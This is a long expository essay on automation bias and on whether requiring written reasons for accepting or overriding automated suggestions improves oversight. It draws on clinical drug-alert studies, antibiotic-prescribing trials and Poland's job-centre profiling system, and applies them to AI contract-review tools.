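The effect that Tao and colleagues found probably did not require an audience. The students who wrote reasons were anonymous and ungraded, so they could write "worth adding" without consequences. They discussed the exercise in class afterwards, but so did the students who wrote no reasons.

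Research on automated flight systems suggests that accountability can nevertheless help. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a simulation in which students monitored gauges with the help of an automated aid. They knew that the gauges were always right and the aid could be wrong, but on average they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report.

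The finding did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. They report that telling the pilots they were accountable had no significant effect, but that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people careful, or careful pilots may just tend to feel responsible. Adding a lawyer's name to a log entry might therefore achieve little if the lawyer already feels responsible or does not believe anyone will read the entry.

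Higher stakes may not be enough either. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points, and by 11 when participants had more at stake. The advice also made people about 30 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement, and raising the stakes did not significantly change that. Tao's students did not have the option to withhold judgement. One rejected the fabricated theory while saying they were "not really sure if it is true". A contract tool should let a reviewer who is similarly unsure escalate the suggestion.

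### Evidence from professionals

Professionals might write better reasons than students, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that experts as well as novices become complacent about automation, and that simple practice does not overcome it. None of the studies of professionals described here required participants to give a reason for every acceptance and rejection of an AI suggestion, as Tao and colleagues' experiment did.

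The strongest evidence that written reasons can change professional decisions comes from antibiotic prescribing. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with 248 clinicians, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. In one group, software prompted clinicians to justify any antibiotic they prescribed against the guidelines. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the software warned clinicians that colleagues could see the justification in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

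Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in the group that had to give reasons, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. After adjustment, the requirement accounted for a fall of seven percentage points. The researchers also emailed some clinicians, including some who had to give reasons, a comparison of their prescribing with that of the best performers. By the same measure, these emails accounted for a fall of about five points. AAFP, the American association of family doctors, attributes the results largely to peer pressure and to doctors knowing that they were being observed. So in this case, being observed probably mattered as well as having to write reasons.

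The clinicians knew from the guideline which choice needed defending, and they were not judging AI suggestions. In contract review, nobody knows in advance whether the AI's redline or the existing clause is better. Social pressure to follow the tool would reduce overrides of both sound and flawed suggestions.

Another way to help professionals is to direct their attention to doubtful suggestions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors with AI training diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. One group had only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models, and scored 7.6 percentage points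 higher on diagnostic reasoning.

A contract department could combine the two ideas by asking for a written reason only when a second model disagrees with the first. Reviewers would write far fewer than 40 reasons. But both models might miss the same mistake, and their agreement could make the reviewer less likely to notice it.

A planned medical trial comes closer to combining AI output with written reasons. In *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a machine-learning model identifies patients at higher risk of an overdose. If a doctor then starts one of these patients on opioids, orders a high dose or combines opioids with certain sedatives, the software prompts the doctor for a justification. The trial could show whether such prompts change doctors' decisions about patients an AI has flagged. It will not test Tao and colleagues'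 rule of requiring reasons for both acceptance and rejection, because doctors who decide against the risky prescription will not have to give a reason.

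## When only disagreement costs effort: an annotation experiment and Polish job centres

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, accepting a suggestion took as much writing as rejecting it. Many tools prompt for a reason only when the reviewer rejects a suggestion, so a reviewer who is unsure can save work by accepting. This design looks efficient because a company mostly wants to know where its reviewers disagree with the tool.

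The evidence on this comes from two sources outside contract work, a large experiment in checking data and a scoring system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019.

### How much doubt justifies a rejection?

A small model shows why the extra work matters. Suppose a reviewer assigns probability p to a suggestion being flawed. The reviewer loses L by accepting a flawed suggestion and W by rejecting a sound one. Documenting a rejection takes d more effort than documenting an acceptance.

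The expected cost of accepting is pL, and the expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p)W + d. The reviewer does better by rejecting when

p > (W + d) / (L + W)

Let L = 10 and W = 2, so a missed error is five times as bad as a wrong override. If d = 0, the reviewer rejects any suggestion with more than a 17% chance of being flawed. If d = 4, the threshold rises to 50%. If d = 10, it reaches 100%, and the reviewer accepts even suggestions that are certainly wrong.

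A hypothetical review of 100 suggestions shows the overall effect. The reviewer correctly estimates that 60 of them each have a 5% chance of being flawed, 30 each have a 30% chance and 10 each have an 80% chance. On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Same documentation either way (d = 0) | Extra documentation for rejections (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions rejected | 40 | 10 |
| Missed errors | 3 | 12 |
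| Wrong overrides | 23 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 86 |
| Cost of the mistakes | 76 | 124 |

With the extra documentation, the reviewer makes more correct decisions but does more damage. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas here a missed error does five times as much damage as a wrong override.

L and W measure the losses the reviewer feels, which may be only a small part of what the company loses. If a lawyer feels a tenth of each loss, L falls to 1 and W to 0.2, and documentation effort of 1 is enough to stop every rejection. So a form that seems trivial next to a $300,000 liability can still change what a busy employee does.

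Requiring a reason for both choices would bring d back to about zero. The model leaves out any effect that writing a reason has on the reviewer's judgement, which was the main benefit in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) analyse a different deterrent to disagreeing. In their model, a recommendation acts as a default, and people who depart from it suffer an extra loss only if they turn out to be wrong. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may be in trouble if the defendant then commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest the extra loss could come from audits and public criticism, or from people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

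If Δ is that extra loss, their threshold in the notation used here is (W + Δ) / (L + W + Δ). The threshold is 37.5% when Δ = 4 and 50% when Δ = 8. It stays below 100% however large Δ becomes, because a reviewer who is certain that a suggestion is wrong has no reason to fear blame for rejecting it. Paperwork is different because the reviewer has to do it even when the rejection is obviously right.

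An override log can discourage disagreement in both ways, because it takes time to fill in and names the person who disagreed. If the log also named whoever accepted each flawed suggestion, that would counteract the effect by raising L.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people follow recommendations too often and make less use of information that they have and the algorithm lacks. For Haddad, that information would be the email approving the 24-month cap. McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the tool instead of the log. It should make a recommendation less often if people find that recommendation burdensome to reject, and it can make none when its prediction is uncertain. A contract tool could highlight a liability clause without proposing new wording. The lawyer would then have no default to depart from, but would also lose any information the redline contained. This is all theoretical,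 and McLaughlin and Spiess did not test the remedies on reviewers.

### Checking figures that "the AI" had extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how extra work affected 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's indirect emissions in 2020, and the participant had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

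Some participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. This is more like a contract tool that requires a lawyer to draft an alternative before rejecting a redline than one that requires a reason for the rejection.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, of which four came with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. They made the figures in the first three tables either all correct or all wrong to test the effect of first impressions, and found no meaningful difference in how people judged the rest.

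Participants who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They missed more errors and made fewer wrong overrides, as the model predicts. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, or about one fewer wrong decision for every seven people. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy no longer differed between the groups, but these participants still made fewer corrections and fewer wrong overrides.

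The paper's abstract reports that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but it leaves out the fall in wrong overrides and the accuracy result. The requirement made people more reluctant to correct the AI. Whether that made them worse at the task, as the abstract alone would suggest, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error in a contract does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the requirement reduces total harm only if it prevents more than five wrong overrides for each additional missed error.

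There are at least two possible reasons for the fall in wrong overrides. People may have avoided the extra work whenever they were in doubt, or they may have started looking for the right value and found that the AI's figure was correct. The second would be a real improvement in checking. A lawyer drafting an alternative to a redline might also find that the redline already covers what is needed. The experiment doesn't show which reason mattered more.

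The type of error made a much bigger difference than the requirement did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

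The contract equivalent of a misspelt figure is a cap of 21 months where the draft says 12. A definition error is more like a redline that treats a service credit as a refund. If contract reviewers have the same difficulty, making rejection easier would help little with definition errors, because reviewers have to notice an error before they can reject it.

Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. An auditor who looked for suspiciously quick decisions in an override log might therefore not find many of the missed errors either.

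A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical among them corrected more figures, missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also made more wrong overrides. The link held after adjustment, and Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance.

This evidence is not a good reason to staff a contract team with sceptics. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. Most suggestions from a usable contract tool should be sound, and the same scepticism could then lower accuracy.

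Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half of the participants learned before they started that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75, a bonus worth 7.5 pence to the average participant. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already trying as hard as they could. The last explanation fits the definition errors, since trying harder does little to help someone who doesn't understand the rule.

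If the drop in corrections is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects. A legal department could let a reviewer reject a redline with one click and have a colleague draft the replacement. The reviewer would still have to do some explaining, because the colleague would need to know what was wrong with the redline.

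The crowdworkers completed the experiment in a single sitting and had no manager and no stake in the emissions data. The researchers leave to future work whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required extra documentation and justification. Polish job centres imposed much the same requirement on their clerks for five years.

### How Poland sorted its unemployed

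In 2014 the Polish labour ministry gave the country's job centres software that used a simple points formula, rather than AI, to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". Like contract reviewers, clerks could accept the result or change it.

The formula used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, including age, sex, disability and time out of work, came from existing records, and the clerk entered the rest during an interview. The software added up the points and proposed a profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the approximate share of people in each profile.

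| Profile | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I: likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Limited, but included grants for starting a business |
| II: needs support | About two thirds | The widest range |
| III: far from finding work | About 30% | Special programmes that few job centres ran |

A wrong profile could harm an unemployed person, because people in profile III could not use most of the regular help, even if the job centre was offering it to others. Nobody can say how many errors the clerks missed, because there was no set of correct profiles to compare with. The ministry had adjusted the formula's points until the profiles split the unemployed in roughly the proportions it wanted, at first 20% in profile I, 60% in II and 20% in III, rather than basing them on a study of who later found work.

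Clerks could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification into the system. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software also displayed a highlighted warning that clerks "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The ministry could see those changes.

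Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. AlgorithmWatch, using early statistics, reports a similar share of just under 1 in 100. The share may have been higher in later years, but it stayed below 4%.

Yet 49.3% of clerks had used the option at least once. Both figures can be true because there were 234 unemployed people per clerk in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 profiles is one or two. So clerks knew they could override the system, but hardly any can have done so routinely.

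The ministry did read clerks' justifications. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on a ministry report analysing why clerks had changed profiles in 2014. But clerks who disagreed with a profile and accepted it anyway left no justification for the ministry to analyse.

The unemployed were in no position to point out mistakes. To keep them from tailoring their replies, the ministry advised clerks not to show them the questionnaire or the possible answers. One man told the researchers that the interview had caught him off guard and that he did not know what the profiles were or which one he had.

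Not every override would have helped the person concerned. In its training materials, the ministry told clerks they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, and a clerk could use that rule either to correct a mistake or to act on a prejudice.

### Why did clerks change so few profiles?

One explanation, based on the model, is that clerks accepted doubtful profiles to avoid writing a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this as one of the reasons. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, so taking two minutes to type a justification would have made it almost 40% longer.

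Lack of time could have had the same effect without any justification rule. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. At that speed, a clerk may never conclude that a profile is wrong. In that case, p stays low in the model because clerks have not checked the profiles, and abolishing the justification rule would change little.

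Fear of blame also played a part. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks worried about repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. This worry corresponds to the extra loss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and the green warning must have increased it.

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, the clerks were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so their reluctance does not seem to have come from simple agreement. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) describes a 2016 ministry survey of job centres. Of the 327 that answered, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed.

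But a clerk can dislike a system and still find most of its results acceptable. The most common complaint in the survey, from 87.8% of job centres, was that the law attached the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. Clerks could not have fixed that by moving someone to another profile. Agreement may therefore explain much of the low share, though probably not all of it.

The clerks also had little to gain from an override. A wrong profile mostly hurt the unemployed person, so L was small for the clerk. People in profile III even meant less work. One clerk called it "a big plus" not to have to take care of them, because this left more time for people the clerk could help. For people in profile I, the law let job centres offer profile II services in exceptional cases, so a clerk could send one of them on a course without changing the profile.

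Finally, some clerks influenced the result through the answers they chose, without recording an override. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. One clerk chose "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" for another who seemed dirty. Conditional answers were another common difficulty. If someone would commute three hours a day but only for a good salary, the clerk had to decide whether that counted as willingness to commute.

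These choices changed the score before the software proposed a profile. The clerk could then accept the proposal, and the system would record agreement. The 0.58% therefore understates how much the clerks shaped the outcome, though nobody knows by how much.

Contract reviewers could do the same. A lawyer who is tired of explaining why a 24-month cap is acceptable could choose a playbook with no rule on caps. The tool would then make no suggestion, and the override log would not show the disagreement. A company that asks for reasons only when reviewers reject a suggestion should also record who changes the playbook or the facts entered about a deal.

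Lack of time and fear of blame are the most directly supported explanations, since AlgorithmWatch gives them as the clerks' own reasons. The effort of writing a justification probably added to both. That effort cannot fully explain what clerks did, because practice varied between job centres even though all had the same software and the same rule. AlgorithmWatch found that in many places the computer in effect made the decision, while in others clerks treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how clerks oversaw it.

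The ministry could have measured the effect of the justification rule by dropping it in some job centres and keeping it in others. Instead, the rule, the warning and the heavy workload were all present at once, so the low share is consistent with the model but does not confirm it.

### The court ruling and the end of profiling

Outsiders did more than the clerks' overrides to expose the system's faults. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, examined statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and recommended a right to appeal against the profile. It also went to court for the questions and scoring rules, which the ministry had kept secret. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that unclear questions could put people in the wrong profile.

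Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. In Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), the judges unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation. Their main objection was that parliament should have specified by statute which personal data the system could use. They gave the government 12 months to respond. They also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile.

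The tribunal did not base its ruling on whether clerks could override the software or how seldom they did. Listing the system's data in a statute could have met the tribunal's objection, and clerks might have gone on accepting more than 99% of the system's results.

Parliament instead abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. They kept the questionnaire as an optional aid. According to Flaszyńska, the ministry later revised it so that staff could type an answer instead of choosing one from the list, which lets a clerk record that a person is homeless.

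## Hospital drug alerts: override reasons at high volume

Polish clerks had to justify changing a profile, and they rarely changed one. Hospital doctors often have to give a reason for overriding a drug alert too, but they still override about nine in ten. Hospitals have logged millions of these decisions, and researchers have checked samples against patients' records. The findings below all come from medicine, and the contract examples are included only for comparison.

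### From order to override

When a doctor orders a drug on screen, the software checks the order against the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results. If it finds a possible problem, such as two drugs that interact, it shows an alert. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh that used "soft stops", alerts that a doctor can always override, unlike "hard stops", which block the order. The doctor could cancel the order, change it, or override the alert. To override it, the doctor had to pick an entry from a drop-down list and could then add free text.

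A contract tool that flags clauses works in much the same way, comparing a clause with a playbook rule. Both systems lack information the user has. The hospital system may have no record that the doctor plans extra blood tests, just as the contract tool had no access to the email approving Haddad's 24-month cap.

Doctors override much more often than the Polish clerks did, partly because following an alert can take more work than overriding it. A doctor who follows an alert may have to find another drug or work out a new dose, while overriding takes a click or two. A contract tool that offers a ready-made redline resembles the Polish case, since accepting the redline is easier than explaining a rejection. But if the tool only flags a risk, as a hospital alert does, acting on the flag means drafting a new clause, so a busy lawyer has a reason to dismiss it.

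### How often are the overrides right?

*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports that prescribers overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten US sites. In Riyadh, the override rate was 95.2% across 4.4 million alerts of all types. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

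Researchers check whether overrides are right by having pharmacists or doctors compare a sample with the patients' records, using criteria set in advance. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covers a hospital where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert.

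| Reason for the alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Patient already has the same or a similar drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers a substitute | 82.5% |
| Interaction with another drug | 62% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% |
| Patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Appropriate and inappropriate overrides correspond to correct and wrong overrides in the contract grid. This hospital could have removed many duplicate-drug alerts with little risk, but its doctors needed to take the kidney alerts more seriously.

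Another hospital could not safely assume that these conclusions apply to it. In Riyadh, reviewers judged only 16 of 37 overrides of new-allergy alerts appropriate. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of interaction-alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, but the 0% figure comes from only 15 overrides.

### Overrides that led to harm

An inappropriate override does not always hurt the patient. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reviewers examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 81.6% appropriate. Patients received the drug in 1,636 of these cases, and 56 cases involved an injury that the drug caused or might have caused. The rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 after appropriate ones. In 52 of the 56 cases, the injury could have had another cause.

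Based on the two rates, about 43 of the 56 injuries followed appropriate overrides, because these were far more common than wrong ones. An appropriate override can still lead to injury, since a risky drug can be the best choice for a very sick patient. Preventing every wrong override would therefore have prevented only about 13 of the injuries, though these were the easiest to justify preventing.

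Other research supports the link between inappropriate overrides and harm. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked at injuries found more of them after these overrides. But injuries were rare in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), which reviewed more than 47,000 overrides. Most were appropriate and harmless, and the researchers identified seven injuries.

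### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many that do not matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss those that could prevent harm.

At the Riyadh hospitals, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Nearly 80% of all alerts, including those for outpatients, warned of duplicate drugs. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths for a 9 mg dose of the blood thinner warfarin could set off several of these warnings. Reviewers found that about 80% of a sample of overridden alerts had fired as their rules required, but that about 80% of the overrides were appropriate, which means the rules were too broad.

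Prescribers who see more alerts seem to override a larger share. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, those with more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5%, compared with an average of 70% for the others. Only 29.4% of a sample of the overrides were appropriate. These results are consistent with alert fatigue but do not prove it, since prescribers with many alerts may treat different patients.

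Changing software can undo years of work to reduce alerts. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared a hospital's own system, which staff had tuned over time, with the commercial system that replaced it. The new system had much higher alert and override rates. A legal department that switches vendors could similarly lose the exceptions it has added to its playbook.

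Better-targeted alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had a record of taking such a painkiller before, but only 4% otherwise. Contract reviewers might likewise dismiss a warning about a clause because it caused no trouble in last year's agreement, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that the clause is safe.

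### What doctors enter as a reason

Hospitals collect reasons partly to help whoever handles the prescription next, such as a pharmacist who might otherwise have to phone the doctor to ask why they overrode an alert. In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) tested this at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres. Prescribers had to type a reason when they overrode a "critical" interaction alert, but 53% of the entries were blank, probably because the software accepted a space as a reason. Only 20% of the entries would have helped a pharmacist judge the risk.

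A drop-down list can ensure that every override has an entry, but the entry may not give a reason. In Riyadh, doctors chose "Physician Approved Override" for 43.4% of overrides and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for another 37.7%, so about four in five log entries showed only that an override had happened. Doctors typed free text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of that was nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Yet reviewers judged nearly 80% of the sampled overrides appropriate, so a meaningless entry is poor evidence that the decision was wrong.

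The lists of override reasons are often bad. Wright and colleagues found between three and 100 options per site, and seven of the ten sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Prescribers chose irrelevant reasons nearly 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many people pick the first item or a random one to get past the screen, though they cannot tell from their data how often this happens.

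Even when doctors give a relevant reason for overriding an alert, they may not do what it says. The most common category in Wright and colleagues' data was "will monitor or take precautions", but choosing it usually did not order a blood test or a heart scan. The doctor had to order those separately and could forget. A contract reviewer might similarly choose "will fix in the next draft". A tool could turn that choice into a task with a deadline and block signing until someone completes the task.

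Codes and free text can also record different reasons for the same kind of decision. Seidling, Paterno and colleagues (2010), in *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides*, compared two prescribing systems that had the same interaction rules but recorded override reasons differently, one with a list and the other with a text box. The reasons matched in only 46% of cases. Doctors with a text box often explained why an alert was inappropriate, which the list had no option for, but they also worded "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways.

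The log can be wrong about the decision as well as the reason. Nearly 12,000 of the overrides in Wright and colleagues' data came with a reason that indicated agreement, such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug". The log can also show an override as an acceptance. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many doctors who had apparently followed an alert later ordered the same drug again, so the researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override.

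### Angry comments and broken alerts

Partners HealthCare in Boston found serious faults in its alerts because a student researcher happened to notice how annoyed the override comments sounded. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked the alerts systematically, including reminders about tests and treatments as well as drug warnings (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

Of 282 alert rules in use, 120 had at least ten free-text comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of these rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of all rules in use. A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked most of the time. The researchers did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so they may also have missed some broken rules.

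One alert warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or had gone 90 days without a potassium test. A doctor complained that "there was a K done!", meaning a potassium test. Investigators found that the alert fired whenever the result field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", meaning that blood cells in the sample had burst. After staff corrected the rule, weekly firings fell from 977 to 474.

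Another comment, "He is on beta blocker!", helped reveal that a rule recommending beta blockers did not recognise carvedilol as one. Someone also wrote "you are stupid", which at least showed that the alert was worth reviewing.

Ranking rules by how often they attracted comments was worse than a random order at finding faulty rules. Ranking them with a simple list of words and punctuation that signalled frustration did much better, with 16 faulty rules in the top 20, compared with about 12 or 13 expected from a random order. A trained text classifier found 17, too small an improvement to justify the extra work. Because the comments averaged only 25 characters, the hospital decided to email all of them to the responsible team every day, highlighting those that signalled frustration.

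These results are compatible with the poor quality of most override reasons, because a hospital may need only one doctor to write what is wrong with a rule that fires thousands of times in order to repair it, provided that somebody reads the comment. Auditing individual decisions still requires a usable reason for each one.

A coded override reason can also point to faulty alerts, but less precisely. In the intensive care units at Brigham and Women's, prescribers could choose "Inaccurate warning" as their reason. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) found that they did so for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of these and agreed that the warning was inaccurate in 66% of them, including 40 of the 48 about allergies. But staff corrected the patient's allergy record in only one case, so the same false warning could appear again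 at the next prescription.

### Clearing out alerts at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a programme called Clickbusters, in which clinicians volunteered to review alerts one by one, with points and prizes for those who made the most difference. Before the programme began, the hospital had 419 alerts that fired 488,425 times a week, according to *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022). Of those firings, 42,982 interrupted the user's work.

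Some alerts had faults that were obvious on review. VUMC's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020) mentions an alert that prompted anaesthetists to give weight-loss advice to patients who were unconscious in the operating theatre. Another prompted staff to refer patients to a programme that no longer existed.

The volunteers reviewed about a fifth of the alerts, and the hospital removed some and narrowed others. The number of alerts triggered each week fell by 71,227, or 15% (VUMC, 2022). The announcement calls these alerts interruptive, but the drop is larger than the hospital's total number of interruptive alerts, so the figure must cover alerts of every kind. It shows that staff had fewer alerts to deal with, but not whether they paid more attention to the remaining ones or whether any of the deleted alerts would have prevented an error.

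### The hard-stop trial

If doctors ignore alerts, a hospital could make the alerts impossible to click past. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, summarise a randomised trial they published with colleagues in 2010. It concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely.

The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. For one group, the software refused to process an order that would combine the drugs. A clinician could get past this nearly hard stop by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The other group had the usual safeguard, a phone call from a pharmacist.

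In 57% of cases, clinicians facing the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The difference was largest in the first three months and then shrank, but some of it remained at the end.

The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive preventive treatment with it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or blood clot caused by the delays, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. The board had initially wondered whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group.

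The trial does not settle whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers did not count the bleeding it prevented. It does show that a large rise in compliance can come with delays that a compliance figure does not capture. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom is quoted as concluding that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". One suitable case is an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient.

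Requiring a response may not be enough. A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested an alert about combining warfarin with common painkillers. The alert worked no better than a passive one that needed no response.

More recent alerts have interrupted doctors without blocking them. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) reports that the share of patients with bacterial sinusitis who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after the hospital switched on such an alert. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed, but the increase is large. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to respond to the alert.

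An alert can also let the doctor postpone the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease and chose "Remind me next visit" for another 14.6%. Recording postponements separately from overrides makes the log more accurate. The same option would suit a contract reviewer who is waiting for the finance department to confirm a figure.

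A company could use a hard stop for contracts with uncapped liability, so that nobody could send them for signature without the chief lawyer's approval. The Philadelphia trial suggests naming a deputy who can lift the block at night, and recording how long each blocked contract waits. A late signature is usually less dangerous than a late drug, but it can still leave a company without insurance or a critical service.

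### Applying this to contract review

Like drug alerts, contract tools can cause fatigue if they keep flagging harmless clauses. Grizzle and colleagues suggest that software should stop repeating an alert for a patient once the prescriber has given a sensible reason for overriding it. A contract tool could likewise stop flagging a clause the lawyer has already considered, then flag it again if the wording, the playbook rule or the value of the deal changes.

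Judging by the hospital logs, "Approved by reviewer" also probably doesn't belong on the list of reason codes, because it adds no information beyond the reviewer's name. A short list of reasons for each kind of clause, with a text box for reporting faulty rules, would be more useful. Few legal departments would receive nearly as many comments as the 36,369 that Partners HealthCare collected in under two years, so one person could probably read all of a department's comments. Fixing the errors may be harder than in hospitals, because staff can correct a rule that mistakes a word for a potassium result, but a language model that misreads an indemnity may have no single line of logic to change.

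Lawyers usually have more time than doctors to consider each decision. Seven seconds may be enough to recognise a familiar drug warning, but Haddad had 13 minutes to consider the liability cap. Contract reviewers may therefore give better reasons than doctors, though they may lose this advantage when they have 40 redlines to review before a deadline.

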